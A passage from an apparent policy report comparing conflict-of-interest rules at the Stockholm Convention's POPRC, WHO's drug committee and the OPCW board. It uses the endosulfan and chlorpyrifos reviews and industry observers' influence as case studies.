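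IPEN, speaking for public interest groups, disagreed that there had been no conflicts. Its representative said one was occurring in plain sight, apparently to derail the review of a chemical. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's summary doesn't name the chemical or the person, but the Committee voted on endosulfan that week. IPEN asked for the declarations to be public and for the form to include examples of different kinds of conflict. The Ecuadorian member agreed that declarations should not be confidential.

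Ecuador's written proposal, which came on the last afternoon, would have asked the Conference to add examples to SC-1/8, including research grants from industry, co-authorship of research papers and membership of industry advisory committees. The member from Sierra Leone, with India's support, doubted that this would add anything, and the secretariat pointed out that the rules already contained examples. Those examples largely covered grants and advisory positions. But the 2005 list does not mention co-authorship, so a member who had written several papers with company scientists without being paid might not have declared them.

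The Indian member suggested that the rules should also cover members' activities with non-governmental organisations, and the World Chlorine Council, an industry association, supported the idea. The change would have exposed ties to groups such as IPEN, and some of those present may have taken it as a reply to IPEN's accusation. The request was still reasonable, because the main questions on the 2005 form concern bodies with commercial interests. Only the open question at the end would require a member who helped run a campaign against a pesticide to mention it. WHO's guidelines include a very similar case among their examples of bias that an expert should disclose, in which the expert leads an organisation that has repeatedly taken a fixed public position on the issue under review.

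IPEN's representative did not oppose a wider scope and said that many civil society groups were concerned about more than financial conflicts. With time running short, she suggested recording Ecuador's proposal in the meeting report and returning to it later. Ecuador agreed, and the Committee adopted the closed sessions and a revised form without changing the draft decision. It also asked the secretariat to analyse members' declarations so that the Conference could assess how well the rules were working.

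### What the amendments changed

The Conference approved the closed sessions and the revised form in decision SC-4/20 in 2009, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Briefing Note on the 5th Meeting of the POPRC*. The Conference also suggested that, if a conflict arose, the Committee's chair should consult the Conference's president and the treaty's Executive Secretary, who heads the secretariat.

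In 2010, the Committee turned this suggestion into a proposed amendment to its terms of reference. Under the text on the Stockholm Convention's decision page, the three would consult "with a view to making a decision" on the member's participation in work on a particular chemical. Several members asked whether a conflict over one chemical would affect their work on others. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *6th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee (POPRC-6)* (2010) reports that Arndt explained the member could follow that item as an observer but could not help decide it.

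The Conference amended the terms of reference in April 2011, in decision SC-5/11. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *5th Meeting of the Conference of the Parties (COP5)* (2011) mentions only one deletion, which concerned waste, so the paragraph on conflicts presumably passed as the Committee had drafted it.

The changes added a quick way to handle a member's conflict of interest over a single chemical. The chair no longer has to wait for the next Conference, and the member can keep working on everything else. The wording doesn't make clear whether the chair decides after consulting the other two or all three must agree. It also doesn't cover conflicts involving the chair. The Conference still appears to decide whether to suspend a member from the Committee's work as a whole.

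The amendments did not make the declarations public. The Convention's members page still lists SC-1/8, with the 2009 form, as the rule members must follow.

### What outsiders can find out

The secretariat keeps POPRC members' declarations. According to the Stockholm Convention's account of the procedure, it can share the information with the Conference, its Bureau and its subsidiary bodies "as deemed appropriate". If someone questions the objectivity of a particular meeting, only the Conference can order wider disclosure and set its conditions. Since the Committee also discusses conflicts in closed session, the public has no regular way under the rules to learn what members declared or whether anyone stepped aside. An observer in the room could not have checked Arndt's 2008 claim that no member had a conflict, though it may well have been right.

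This secrecy protects privacy and may help recruit experts. The form covers a partner's finances as well as the expert's, and SC-1/8 is also supposed to encourage "experienced and competent persons" to serve. A specialist from a country with only a few toxicologists might refuse if serving meant publishing the household's investments.

WHO keeps the forms confidential but publishes a summary of the relevant interests, which the chair reads aloud at the start of the meeting. The published summary can be as brief as "significant shareholding" in a named company, a term WHO uses for holdings worth more than $5,000. Readers learn the type of interest and its rough size without seeing the person's accounts. A similar summary from the POPRC would have given Ecuador and IPEN much of what they wanted while keeping the forms confidential.

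WHO's documents are inconsistent about how much it will publish. On the form, WHO tells experts that reports will include a summary of all declarations and of any action taken. The guidelines require disclosure only when WHO excludes an expert from part of the work or admits the expert on condition that the interest is made public. Under the guidelines, WHO could therefore leave out interests that staff consider insignificant and the names of experts whom they excluded completely.

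WHO states that ECDD members have no conflicts of interest, but some members may still have declared interests that staff judged to be minor. The declarations section of a particular ECDD report may give more detail, since the guidelines require the public report of every advisory meeting to include such a section, along with short biographies of the experts.

Outsiders can also comment before a WHO committee meets. For meetings that help develop technical norms and standards, WHO should publish the candidates' names and short biographies and allow at least two weeks for comments on undisclosed interests or biases. A former colleague or a rival company may know about a consultancy that an internet search would not find. But units can ask for a waiver, and according to the guidelines, WHO was still introducing the process. The earlier version of the guidelines does not list it.

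The OPCW Board's rules do not require public disclosure of members' interests. Members' reports go to the Director-General and the rest of the Board, which meets in closed session. The Director-General reports a dismissal to the member states "as appropriate". Fellow specialists may judge a conflict better than the public would, but they also have to keep working with the person concerned.

### An invented toxicologist

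In this invented case, a chemical manufacturer gave a university toxicologist's laboratory a $150,000 research grant, which ended three years ago. The toxicologist's partner owns $8,000 of shares in the manufacturer. One of the three committees is about to consider a substance that the manufacturer sells.

**At the POPRC**, the toxicologist must declare both the grant, because it falls within the four-year period, and the shares, because a partner's shares count like the expert's own. The form requires only the manufacturer's name, the type of interest, whose it is and the year the grant ended. The toxicologist's government may then designate somebody else. If it does not, the secretariat may raise the matter with the government and take it to the Bureau, but neither interest automatically disqualifies the toxicologist under SC-1/8.

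If the toxicologist becomes a member, the Committee can discuss the matter in its closed session, and the chair then consults the Conference president and the Executive Secretary. Most likely, the toxicologist will sit as an observer for this one chemical and take full part in the rest of the meeting. But the three of them could decide that an old grant and some shares of unknown value are not an "appreciable" conflict, the form's word. SC-1/8 calls for consistent, case-by-case judgement and sets no threshold.

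**At WHO**, the toxicologist also has to report both interests, including their amounts. Staff could reasonably discount the grant. WHO counts anything from the past four years as current, but an interest that has ended can still be insignificant if it is unlikely to affect the expert now. That would depend largely on whether the toxicologist led the project and hopes for more money from the same source. The shares are harder to dismiss because they are a current stake in the outcome and are worth more than $5,000. The question about investments would not have covered shares worth $4,000.

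The easiest solution for WHO is to invite another toxicologist, but then the public would probably learn nothing about the shares. If the toxicologist who owns the shares knows the substance better than anyone else, WHO could instead let that person present their research and leave before the committee decides on its recommendation. The other participants would then hear about the shares, and the report would mention them.

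**At the OPCW**, the toxicologist may have nothing to report. Rule 7 covers activities in which a member "is involved", and the grant is over. The partner owns the shares, which is arguably not an activity of the toxicologist's. A careful member would disclose the grant and the shares anyway, because Rule 7 also covers the appearance of impartiality and Rule 8 covers private affairs. The Director-General would then inform the rest of the Board and might reasonably take no further action. The rule's stronger measures fit the case badly, because the toxicologist cannot give up a grant that has ended and may not be able to make a partner sell shares, and leaving the Board would be disproportionate for $8,000 of stock.

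Timing could change the result at the first two committees. In just over a year, the toxicologist will no longer have to declare the grant to either the POPRC or WHO, although the laboratory's relationship with the manufacturer may be just as close. Both forms cover only current shareholdings, so the partner's shares would also go undeclared if the partner sold them shortly before the toxicologist filled in the form. The sale would remove the financial stake, which is the rules' purpose, but officials might never know that it had existed.

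| | POPRC | ECDD | OPCW Board |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members report | Mainly commercial interests, with an open question | Commercial and other interests, public positions, with an open question | Any activity that could affect impartiality or its appearance |
| Period covered | Four years for jobs, paid work and support; current patents and shares | Four years for jobs and support; three for public positions; current investments | None stated |
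| Family | Partner | Partner and children; other relatives in some cases | Not mentioned |
| Employer | Interests of the employing unit | Support for the research unit; other interests of the employer if known | Not mentioned |
| Amounts | Not required | Required; if missing, WHO assumes the interest is significant | Not mentioned |
| Who receives the information | The government, then the secretariat | WHO staff | The Director-General, who informs the Board |
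| Who decides | Before appointment, the government, subject to confirmation by the Conference; afterwards, the chair with the Conference president and Executive Secretary for one chemical, or the Conference for suspension | WHO staff | The Director-General |
| Possible measures | Observer status for one chemical; temporary suspension | Disclosure; partial or total exclusion | A request to end the activity or leave the Board's work; dismissal for just cause |
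| What the public sees | No routine disclosure | A summary of relevant interests; sometimes names for comment before the meeting | No routine disclosure |
| Likely result for the invented toxicologist | Observes the discussion of that chemical | WHO invites someone else, or the toxicologist leaves before the decision | Possibly nothing to report; if disclosed, probably no action |

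## When the interest belongs to the government that chose the member

The invented toxicologist's grant and shares were private interests. A government can also have a stake in a chemical, and if it has a seat on the POPRC, it chooses one of the chemical's reviewers. This happened with endosulfan, an insecticide the Committee reviewed between 2008 and 2010. India was the largest remaining producer, and its government owned a major endosulfan factory, according to *Expert Panel Says Endosulfan Requires Global Action*, a 2009 press release from Pesticide Action Network, which was campaigning for a ban.

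### A dispute over procedure

In July 2007 the European Community proposed listing endosulfan, but the Committee did not examine the proposal that November. José Tarazona, the Spanish member, asked for a delay because problems inside the EU had prevented the release of some of the data.

The following June, the Indian Chemical Council, an industry association, complained to the treaty secretariat in a letter titled *Information & comments on proceedings/ deliberations of POPRC-3* (2008). Under Article 8 of the treaty, the Committee either passes a proposal at screening or sets it aside. The Council argued that the Committee therefore had no power to postpone and that the proposal had lapsed. It also accused Tarazona of acting as the EU's spokesman: "How could he do or say all this as a member of POPRC?" The question was fair, and campaigners soon raised a similar one about India.

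When the Committee met in October 2008, the Indian and Chinese members urged it to refuse the proposal because of the postponement. Masa Nagai, the UN Environment Programme's legal adviser to the treaty, replied that the Committee had followed due procedure. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, members then voted 24 to 2 to consider the proposal. The Indian and Chinese members voted against, and the member from Sierra Leone and the German chair, Reiner Arndt, abstained.

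The two members raised essentially the same objection as the industry letter. That does not show that the industry directed them, since they may have found the legal argument convincing.

### India's scientific objections

Tarazona, who was no longer a member, presented the European case that endosulfan persists, accumulates, travels long distances and is toxic. He said its half-life in soil was more than six months and that some studies had found it in living things at over 5,000 times its concentration in the surrounding water. Researchers had also detected it in the Arctic. The Indian member disputed the case on all four criteria, and several of his objections deserve to be taken seriously.

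In one objection, he warned against relying on laboratory experiments that might not reflect conditions in the field, and the member from Sierra Leone agreed. The French member answered that the European file also contained field data, which confirmed the laboratory results. Arndt added that the screening criteria do not require field data and that one adequate measure is enough for each criterion. The objection was therefore more relevant to the next stage, the risk profile, than to screening.

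The Indian member also complained about a lack of evidence from the tropics. The French member said that the file covered at least one tropical region. Arndt pointed out that these chemicals evaporate more readily in warm climates, so local data from the tropics may not be relevant to a global review. Even if endosulfan disappears quickly from an Indian field, some of it may evaporate and travel. The French member noted that researchers had found it in the Arctic and the Antarctic, where nobody uses it. Still, a tropical country would understandably want local evidence before giving up a pesticide.

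The complaint about unpublished sources was probably the strongest. The Chinese member said he could not analyse the case properly without access to them. Tarazona replied that the bibliography listed them in full and that members could consult them. The Japanese member thought endosulfan met the criteria, but he too wanted the Committee to make its references public. The Indian member's own evidence had a similar problem. Others could not check the studies he cited because he had not supplied the full papers, although the secretariat had asked members to do so. He said nobody could expect him to produce them.

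He also accused the drafters of having "cherry picked" data on persistence. He asked the Committee not to treat him as an interested party, saying that he represented India's environment ministry, not its industry ministry or industry itself. This reasonably answered a charge of commercial bias, but it also showed that he saw himself as representing a ministry, whereas POPRC members are supposed to serve as experts.

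### Three years of votes

Arndt proposed waiting another year. The Swedish member called for a vote, and a dozen others supported the call. The Indian member argued that the rules of procedure required consensus, but Nagai advised that the treaty's two-thirds rule took precedence. Endosulfan passed screening by 21 votes to none, with Germany, Ghana and Sierra Leone abstaining. India and China refused to take part, but this did not affect the result because 21 was more than two-thirds of all 26 members in the room.

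The member from Sierra Leone then suggested secret ballots for future votes. The Chinese member agreed, but the Czech and Chadian members objected. Secret ballots might help members vote against the wishes of the governments that designated them, but would also stop outsiders from seeing whether members had voted in line with their countries' commercial interests.

The Committee held its first closed session on conflicts of interest in October 2009 and identified none, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Before the meeting, Pesticide Action Network and IPEN were concerned about letting a country with "a clear conflict of interest", such as India, take part in the decision. IPEN was therefore probably also referring to India in 2008, when it spoke of a conflict occurring in plain sight.

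Later that week, the Indian member walked out of the group drafting the risk profile because he felt it was leaving out his information. The others wrote an alternative conclusion for him that the data had significant gaps. Sierra Leone, Japan and Ghana also wanted another year to fill those gaps. Arndt then proposed moving endosulfan forward while the Committee collected more data on its toxicity. The Japanese member accepted this, but the Indian member wanted endosulfan to stay at the risk profile stage, although a year earlier he had insisted that the Committee had no power to postpone a decision.

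The members of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee voted 22 to 1 to advance it, with only India against. In their decision, *POPRC-5/5*, they conceded that the evidence of harm to human health was "not fully conclusive" but considered some of the effects relevant to people.

At the October 2010 meeting, the Colombian member asked whether belonging to a government was itself a conflict of interest. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Nagai answered that members are appointed by the Conference of the Parties and are accountable to it, not to their governments. Nagai described members' legal position but did not address the pressures on an official who returns to a ministry after the meeting.

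India had a new member by then, who asked the Committee to stop work on endosulfan until it had dealt with her predecessor's objections. The Committee voted to recommend listing endosulfan anyway.

| Meeting | Question | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Consider the proposal? | 24 | 2 | 2 |
| 2008 | Does endosulfan pass screening? | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| 2009 | Hold a vote? | 20 | 4 | 2 |
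| 2009 | Adopt the risk profile and advance endosulfan? | 22 | 1 | 3 |
| 2010 | Hold a vote? | 17 | 2 | 10 |
| 2010 | Recommend a listing with exemptions? | 24 | 0 | 5 |

Accounts of the last vote differ slightly. *India holds on to Endosulfan*, from the Centre for Science and Environment (CSE) in Delhi, names only four abstainers: Germany, Ghana, Nigeria and China. The Hindu newspaper reported that India did not vote, so the fifth abstention was probably India's.

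Not every government official in India agreed with the country's position. Benoy Viswam, the forest minister of the state of Kerala, told The Hindu that the national government should not have become a "spokesman" for the pesticide lobby. Kerala had banned endosulfan after villagers near its cashew plantations fell seriously ill. A member who defends "the national interest" may be defending one ministry's view of it.

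### How India came to accept the listing

The Conference of the Parties took up the recommendation in April 2011. Arndt told delegates that all the members present and voting had agreed on it, though five members had abstained. China warned that further votes in the Committee could damage the credibility of the Committee and even of the Conference, and Switzerland pointed out that the Conference could also vote.

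India's delegation reportedly tried to circulate a statement on behalf of the Asia-Pacific countries that endosulfan posed no health hazard, but Bahrain, Qatar and Jordan objected. India then began pressing for consensus because it feared being isolated in a vote. Both claims come from an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, *Endosulfan banned, conditionally*, which relied partly on observers' accounts.

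In the end the Conference agreed without a vote to list endosulfan for elimination, with exemptions for particular pests on particular crops. India supported the decision. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, the Indian delegation noted that the country would have six years to phase out the chemical and could get a five-year extension. The Conference also set up a programme to develop alternatives, and India secured a passage saying that these need to be safe and affordable.

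India's economic interest thus affected the terms of the listing openly, in a political body, which is arguably where such an interest belongs. But it may also have affected three years of scientific review, where nobody had to disclose it.

### Does SC-1/8 cover a government's own stake?

The conflict rules would clearly have covered an Indian member who worked for the state-owned factory. Under the Stockholm Convention's *SC-1/8*, a "commercial entity" is any body with commercial interests, so state ownership makes no difference. But the member in 2008 said he came from the environment ministry, and whether the rules covered him depends on how one reads two other parts of the text.

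Members must declare the interests of the "administrative unit" that employs them. If that unit is only the environment ministry, another ministry's factory is irrelevant and the member can truthfully declare nothing, but if it is the whole Indian government, the factory is a current financial interest that he must declare. The word "unit" favours the narrower reading, as does the form's example of a unit that receives a grant or has a post funded by a company, which seems to describe a laboratory rather than a state.

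The form's open question might also have revealed the factory. IPEN had publicly questioned India's role, so a careful member would have mentioned it there. But an honest answer might have had no consequences, because under SC-1/8 even an apparent conflict requires an interest held by the expert, the partner or the unit.

The rules on funding have a similar gap. Members must disclose any money from a commercial or industrial company that helps them take part in the Committee, but they do not have to disclose money from a ministry, even though the ministry may be defending the same product.

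A broader reading would also have been awkward to enforce. India was responsible for checking its own candidate, so it would have had to decide whether its factory compromised the expert it wanted to send. Before the appointment, the secretariat could have discussed any doubts with India and referred them to the Bureau, but the Bureau could only have made a recommendation.

There is a good argument against disqualifying experts from producing countries. Pesticide Action Network also named China, Israel and South Korea as producers, yet the South Korean member voted to advance endosulfan in 2008 and supported advancing it again in 2009. Excluding that member would have removed a vote for the listing. Producing countries also have information on how farmers use a chemical and what it would cost to replace. A government can also have a stake without owning a factory. The EU had proposed the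 listing, so its member states' experts could hardly have been indifferent to the result.

A narrower rule might work better. When the Committee takes up a chemical, the rule could require each government with a member to declare any enterprise it owns or finances that makes the chemical or a substitute. The member could still take part, but colleagues and observers would know about the interest. WHO's form and the OPCW's rule on impartiality are broad enough to cover an official's work for a government, but neither specifically requires a state to declare what it owns.

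### Chlorpyrifos and an interest without a factory

India resisted the proposal to list chlorpyrifos from an early stage, as Down To Earth's *United Nations Environment Programme's proposal to list chlorpyrifos as POP* reported in 2022. The national interest this time was mainly in farming and manufacturing rather than state ownership. Chlorpyrifos was India's most used insecticide in 2016–17, and India and China have become the biggest producers of it, according to Down To Earth's *India opposes inclusion of insecticide Chlorpyrifos at Stockholm Convention*.

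Part of the Indian case against the listing, as AgriBusiness Global summarises it, was that the country's heat breaks chlorpyrifos down quickly, so it is unlikely to accumulate in living things, and that it does not travel far. The POPRC had already rejected the claim about distance. In 2023 it concluded that the chemical's long-range transport was likely to cause significant harm to health and the environment, according to its *Chlorpyrifos RME for comments* (2024), a draft of the next-stage evaluation.

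At the 2025 Conference, India argued mainly on economic grounds, saying that farmers had no alternatives and that a listing could threaten food security. Pakistan supported the listing, and some delegations said that countries with similar farming conditions had already banned chlorpyrifos or were using something else. Pesticide Action Network had compiled a report on non-chemical alternatives from the Indian authorities' own advice to farmers. These examples weaken the claim that no alternatives exist, though they do not show that every farmer could afford to switch.

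The Committee had recommended exemptions for certain crop pests, cattle ticks and wood preservation. Delegates discussed 11 more, for crops from cotton to onions, and the final listing had 22 exemptions, as Down To Earth's *Countries list hazardous chlorpyrifos for elimination with 22 exemptions under Stockholm Convention* reported. India asked for exemptions, and Cameroon, Kenya and Zambia also wanted some uses to continue.

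Even a strict rule on state-owned companies would not have covered most of this. A government that owns no pesticide factory may still want to protect exporters, farmers and jobs. These aims are legitimate for a government, but they become a problem in a scientific committee if they determine how much evidence a member demands.

### Coca leaf and a government without a seat

Governments had strong interests on both sides of the coca leaf review that the ECDD took up in 2025. The 1961 drug convention lists coca leaf in Schedule I, with cocaine, although people in the Andes have long chewed the leaf and made tea from it. Bolivia, which has a legal domestic coca market, left the convention and rejoined in 2013 with a reservation that permits chewing. Fifteen states, including the United States and the United Kingdom, objected. Bolivia asked for the WHO review in 2023, with Colombia's support.

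Bolivia could start the review, but WHO selects the experts who carry it out, so neither Bolivia nor the governments that wanted to keep coca under strict control could choose them. A paid adviser to Bolivia's government on coca policy would probably have to declare that interest on WHO's form, as would a scientist paid by an agency that destroys coca crops. WHO could then invite other people instead.

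This arrangement keeps interested governments off the committee, but the Commission on Narcotic Drugs decides on any change in coca's status, and its member states can vote according to their own interests. Governments can also put pressure on WHO, which depends on their money and cooperation. Even so, the arrangement makes it easier to distinguish a scientific judgement from a national position than it was in the endosulfan review.

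### What a majority can and cannot correct

Majority voting allowed the review of endosulfan to continue despite India's objections, without anyone having to prove that the Indian member had a conflict of interest. This was an advantage, because the dispute over his motives could probably never have been settled. Under a strict consensus rule, one member could have stopped the review.

Voting works less well when more countries have a stake. Most of the first nine chemicals that the POPRC recommended were largely out of use, which left few governments with much to lose. Endosulfan was still on sale, but only a few members strongly opposed listing it. If a product were more widely used, countries that wanted to protect it could cast all 11 votes needed to defeat a recommendation.

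The majority must also be willing to vote. During the same years, the Committee repeatedly put off a decision on short-chained chlorinated paraffins, a group of industrial chemicals. Doubts were much more widespread in this case. When Arndt tested support for one compromise in 2009, 12 members were for it, nine were against and eight abstained. A year earlier, the Japanese member had argued that scientific questions should not be decided by a vote. A decision on the brominated dioxins was also delayed in 2025 because the chair did not call a vote.

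A vote cannot show whether a dissenter is protecting an industry or has noticed a weakness in the evidence. The members from Ghana and Sierra Leone abstained on endosulfan's screening in 2008, and the member from Sierra Leone had raised some of the same doubts about the data as the Indian member. A majority can override a sound objection as easily as a self-interested one. Publishing the dissenter's full reasons alongside any relevant interests would help readers judge both. In 2009, however, the secretariat told the Indian member that it could not attach his written protest to the meeting report and would only summarise his views.

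A Committee vote also cannot control what governments do afterwards. India lost every substantive vote on endosulfan that it contested in the POPRC, yet it still obtained up to eleven years to phase the chemical out.

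## How companies exert influence without holding a seat

Pesticide companies had no seat on the POPRC during the endosulfan review, but their employees attended its meetings, one as part of India's delegation. Companies can also influence a listing committee's work through the data they supply or withhold and the organisations they fund. Conflict-of-interest forms reveal little of this, because committee members have to fill them in but observers, government delegates and companies do not.

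### Observers at the POPRC

Governments and UN agencies can send people to any POPRC meeting. A trade association or campaign group that is new to the treaty must first apply to the secretariat. According to the Stockholm Convention's *Observers* page, it has to describe itself, its activities or expertise, its links with non-governmental organisations and any network or membership it has. The list does not include its funders. It then only has to register its people for each meeting and send a signed letter confirming that they represent it, which need not disclose whether any of them works for a chemical company.

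Observers can send in information and comment on drafts between meetings. For the September 2026 meeting, the secretariat also scheduled an online pre-meeting for members and registered observers, according to the Stockholm Convention's *Information for participants*. At the meeting, observers can speak in plenary and in contact groups, smaller sessions for working through a disputed text. The Committee can then move the final wording to a members-only drafting group, so an observer may argue for a change without seeing how the members settle it.

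The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *21st Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2025) reports that 30 members and 109 observers from 56 entities attended. It does not give the number of observers from companies or campaign groups, but its account of the plenary gives a rough idea of who spoke. It names eight industry associations and two campaign groups, IPEN and Alaska Community Action on Toxics. The associations represented makers or users of fluorochemicals, medicines, aircraft, cars, plastics, medical devices, measuring instruments and chemicals in general. Seven of the eight spoke on only one agenda item each, while IPEN spoke on five. Observers cannot vote, so their numbers probably matter less than whether they know something the members do not.

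Figures from earlier meetings are not much more helpful. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *4th Meeting of the Persistent Organic Pollutants Review Committee* (2008) counted 57 observers from governments and 43 from non-governmental organisations, and the Bulletin counted 52 and 30 the following year. But UN bodies usually class trade associations as non-governmental organisations. UNEP's list of participants for November 2007 put Alaska Community Action on Toxics under the same heading as CropLife International, the pesticide manufacturers' association, whose four representatives included employees of Syngenta and BASF.

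Even a very small industry can use this access. The 2007 list includes two people from the "industry of leaf-cut ant baits with sulfluramid", one of them the general manager of Dinagro, a Brazilian manufacturer. Sulfluramid is an insecticide made from a chemical closely related to the pollutant PFOS, which the Committee reviewed in its first years. In 2025 the Committee's chair, Peter Dawson, said that controlling leaf-cutting ants would be one of the few acceptable uses of PFOS to continue beyond that year. The manufacturer's trip to Geneva gave it a chance to explain its product to the experts in person. The trip may not have determined the outcome, since Brazilian farmers and officials may have wanted the bait just as much.

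### Affiliations that a name badge leaves out

WHO does not ask observers to declare their interests because it considers their affiliations obvious. At one POPRC meeting on endosulfan, observers' affiliations were apparently not obvious. *Dispatch from Geneva 2*, a campaigner's account that Tupper wrote for Pesticide Action Network, describes the people who came to defend the insecticide.

The most vocal of them, according to Tupper, was S. Ganesan, general manager of Excel Crop Care. The company made 5,500 tons of endosulfan a year, about a quarter of world production, but Ganesan's name tag showed only the Indian Chemical Council. UNEP's 2007 list also mentions only the Council.

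Another speaker, Chuck Hanson, spent five minutes arguing against elimination on behalf of the International Stewardship Centre. Tupper looked up the centre's name in US trademark records and found that the name belonged to Velsicol, a chemical company where Hanson was a vice-president. Velsicol did not make endosulfan, but Tupper wrote that it was the only American manufacturer of the main chemical needed to make it. A member listening to Hanson would have had no easy way of knowing about this connection.

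Tupper accepted that the companies had a right to defend their product but objected to the way they presented themselves. That distinction seems fair. A manufacturer's claim about how farmers use endosulfan may be accurate, but members would probably want to check it more carefully if they knew it came from a manufacturer.

### Company staff on a government's delegation

A company employee can avoid the admission procedure by joining a national delegation, because governments choose their own representatives. Tupper reported that Tirthankar Basu of Hindustan Insecticides, a state-owned company that made 1,600 tons of endosulfan a year, was an official member of India's delegation and spoke with the government's authority.

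A UNEP list from November 2007 offers some independent support for this. It places Basu under India's government and names both the company and the Ministry of Chemicals and Fertilizers. Tupper called Basu an executive, but the list gives the job title as assistant manager for product development. The same delegation included a representative of the drug company Wockhardt and of a federation of Indian chambers of commerce. The list may not be from the meeting Tupper described, and it does not show what anyone said there.

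Dutta (2008) gave a more detailed account of how such a delegation could work. Dutta attended a Rotterdam Convention conference in Rome for an alliance of environmental, labour and health groups, so this account also comes from a campaigner. At an informal meeting of governments to resolve India's objection to listing endosulfan under the convention, an official from India's environment ministry sat between Ganesan and Basu, and the three exchanged notes. When the chair asked India to explain its position, Ganesan answered. Dutta wrote that industry did most of the talking, until the chair and other delegations were unsure whether they were hearing the government or the company. When asked to name his organisation, Basu first said "Indian delegation" and then that he came from an Indian government factory.

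Dutta also claimed that Ganesan had brought a legal challenge to an opinion from the UN Environment Programme's lawyers, and that the Indian official did not have a copy of it. If so, the government may have relied on the industry for its argument as well as its facts.

The chair planned to continue the next day with only the governments that had joined the treaty, which would exclude companies, campaign groups, the United States and Russia. Such a restriction keeps out a company's observers, but not necessarily its employees who attend as part of a government delegation. Campaigners would lose more, because governments that oppose them seldom include them in their delegations.

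Governments can have good reasons to include outsiders in their delegations. Japan's delegation in 2007 included two research scientists from the Mitsubishi Chemical Safety Institute and two people from a consulting firm, alongside officials from its environment and economy ministries. The European Community brought a consultant from Germany. These outsiders may have been analysing data under contract, and a small ministry may have no other way of following a technical discussion. A government that owns a factory is also entitled to send someone who knows how it works. But a company's estimate of the cost of substitutes, for example, can then reach the other participants as a statement by a government.

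### Figures that only the manufacturer has

Companies would still have influence if none of their representatives attended, because the Committee needs information from them and openly asks for it. For example, when a committee of the Stockholm Convention made its 2009 decision on endosulfan, it invited governments and observers to submit information on uses, alternatives and costs by January 2010, about twelve weeks later.

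A discussion of inhalers in 2025 shows how much the Committee can depend on industry for information. The treaty restricts PFOI, a chemical related to the pollutant PFOA, but lets companies use it until 2036 at the latest to make another chemical, PFOB, which is used to produce medicines. The Committee must review whether this exemption is still needed. An association of drug manufacturers told the meeting that companies use about 15 tons of PFOB a year to make inhalers for asthma and chronic lung disease. It estimated that less than 6 grams of PFOI escapes into the environment and said that a finished inhaler contains less than two parts per billion.

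These figures make the exemption look harmless and may be correct, but the association gave an incomplete answer when Valentina Bertato, the Belgian member, asked whether they covered all production or only that of its own members. The association knew of two companies that used PFOB. It described the first company's two plants, in the United States and Sweden, but it was unclear how many firms were involved in making the second company's cystic fibrosis inhalers. Martien Janssen, the Dutch member, asked whether anyone had studied workers' exposure, and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin records no answer.

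Several members thought only one company was separating out PFOI during production, so governments might have little to add. Nosiku Munyinda of Zambia suspected there might be producers in other countries. Xuezhi Xiao of China said the experts he had consulted knew of no Chinese production, but other information suggested there was some. The Committee decided to set up a working group and ask governments and observers for more data.

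The drug manufacturers were also the main source on whether they could do without PFOB. They said they were testing replacements at scale, and that changing the whole process would require new clinical trials and approvals. This is plausible, since regulators review changes to inhalers carefully, but a company that wanted more time would say the same thing. The POPRC asked good questions, but a committee in its position cannot easily find out whether the trials are going as fast as they could. An AI committee that relied on a developer's own tests would have much the same difficulty.

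### What companies do not tell the Committee

A company can also benefit from saying nothing during the Committee's review. It can still ask a government to seek an exemption at the Conference of the Parties, where delegates have less time and less technical help to examine the request. In 2025 governments asked for many exemptions that the Committee had never heard of or had judged unnecessary. Timo Seppälä, the Finnish member, said that some sectors, such as defence, had not provided information and that several industries were not taking part in the Committee's work at all.

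Much of this silence may be innocent. A car can have 9,000 components, and its manufacturer may not know which chemicals its suppliers' suppliers have used. Car makers told the Committee that suppliers resist requests for information that the law does not require them to track. Irish officials said the semiconductor industry had known that two chemicals were under review but learned only late, from a supplier outside the EU, that it was using them. Aerospace companies said their first internal checks tend to overcount uses, and that the number falls as they talk to suppliers. In these cases the companies would have gained by speaking up earlier.

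The Bulletin reports that some members could not tell whether the Committee was failing to reach key industries or whether some of those industries were unwilling to help a process that might ban a chemical they used. Xiao observed that information is easier to collect once the law requires companies to provide it, and suggested that governments may ask for exemptions "just in case" because they are unsure what they will need. This benefits a company that has kept quiet, because its government may ask for an exemption that the company has never had to justify.

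The Committee has responded by seeking more contact with industry. Dawson called for better engagement, and members from the Netherlands, Germany and Argentina suggested approaching companies at the screening or risk profile stage instead of waiting for the last stage. This should lead to fewer surprises at the Conference, but it would also give companies an earlier and longer opportunity to dispute whether a chemical is dangerous. The Committee could limit that risk by asking companies only about uses and alternatives at those early stages.

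Evaluations can also leave out industry information that they should have used. Seppälä recalled a risk management evaluation that had omitted industry data, and wanted a better process. Such an omission can give a government a defensible reason to reopen the Committee's advice.

### Confidential data under the three treaties

Under Article 9 of the Stockholm Convention, information on the health and safety of people and the environment does not count as confidential. Governments that exchange other information must protect its confidentiality on terms they agree with each other. On a plain reading, a study showing that a pesticide harms fish should be open to everyone, while a customer list or a manufacturing recipe can stay private. Sales and cost figures, which matter most when the Committee decides on exemptions, can probably stay private too. A company that tells a government that a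 substitute would double its costs may be able to keep the calculation private.

The Article determines what information governments may treat as secret once they have it, but it does not require a company to hand over a study it has withheld. The POPRC has no power to demand such studies, although national regulators often can before they approve a product.

Industry also collects information that outsiders can use only under conditions it sets. At the 2025 meeting, an international chemical industry association presented a database of plastic additives. It listed 13,375 chemicals, and the association had verified that 4,549 of them were in commercial use. Some of the data came from governments and the UN, and some was licensed. Certain uses of UV-328, a chemical that protects plastics from sunlight, appeared only in industry sources. A committee member could hardly ignore such a database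 but might have trouble checking parts of it.

WHO also asks manufacturers for information when it prepares an ECDD review, because they may have clinical trials and safety reports that nobody else has. Companies can speak at an open session too, but the ECDD then deliberates in private, so they have less opportunity to argue over the wording than observers at the POPRC. A company can decline WHO's request, or send only the studies that help its case. This selective disclosure is a problem mostly for medicines. New street drugs often have no legal manufacturer to ask, so the evidence comes from police laboratories, hospitals and poison centres.

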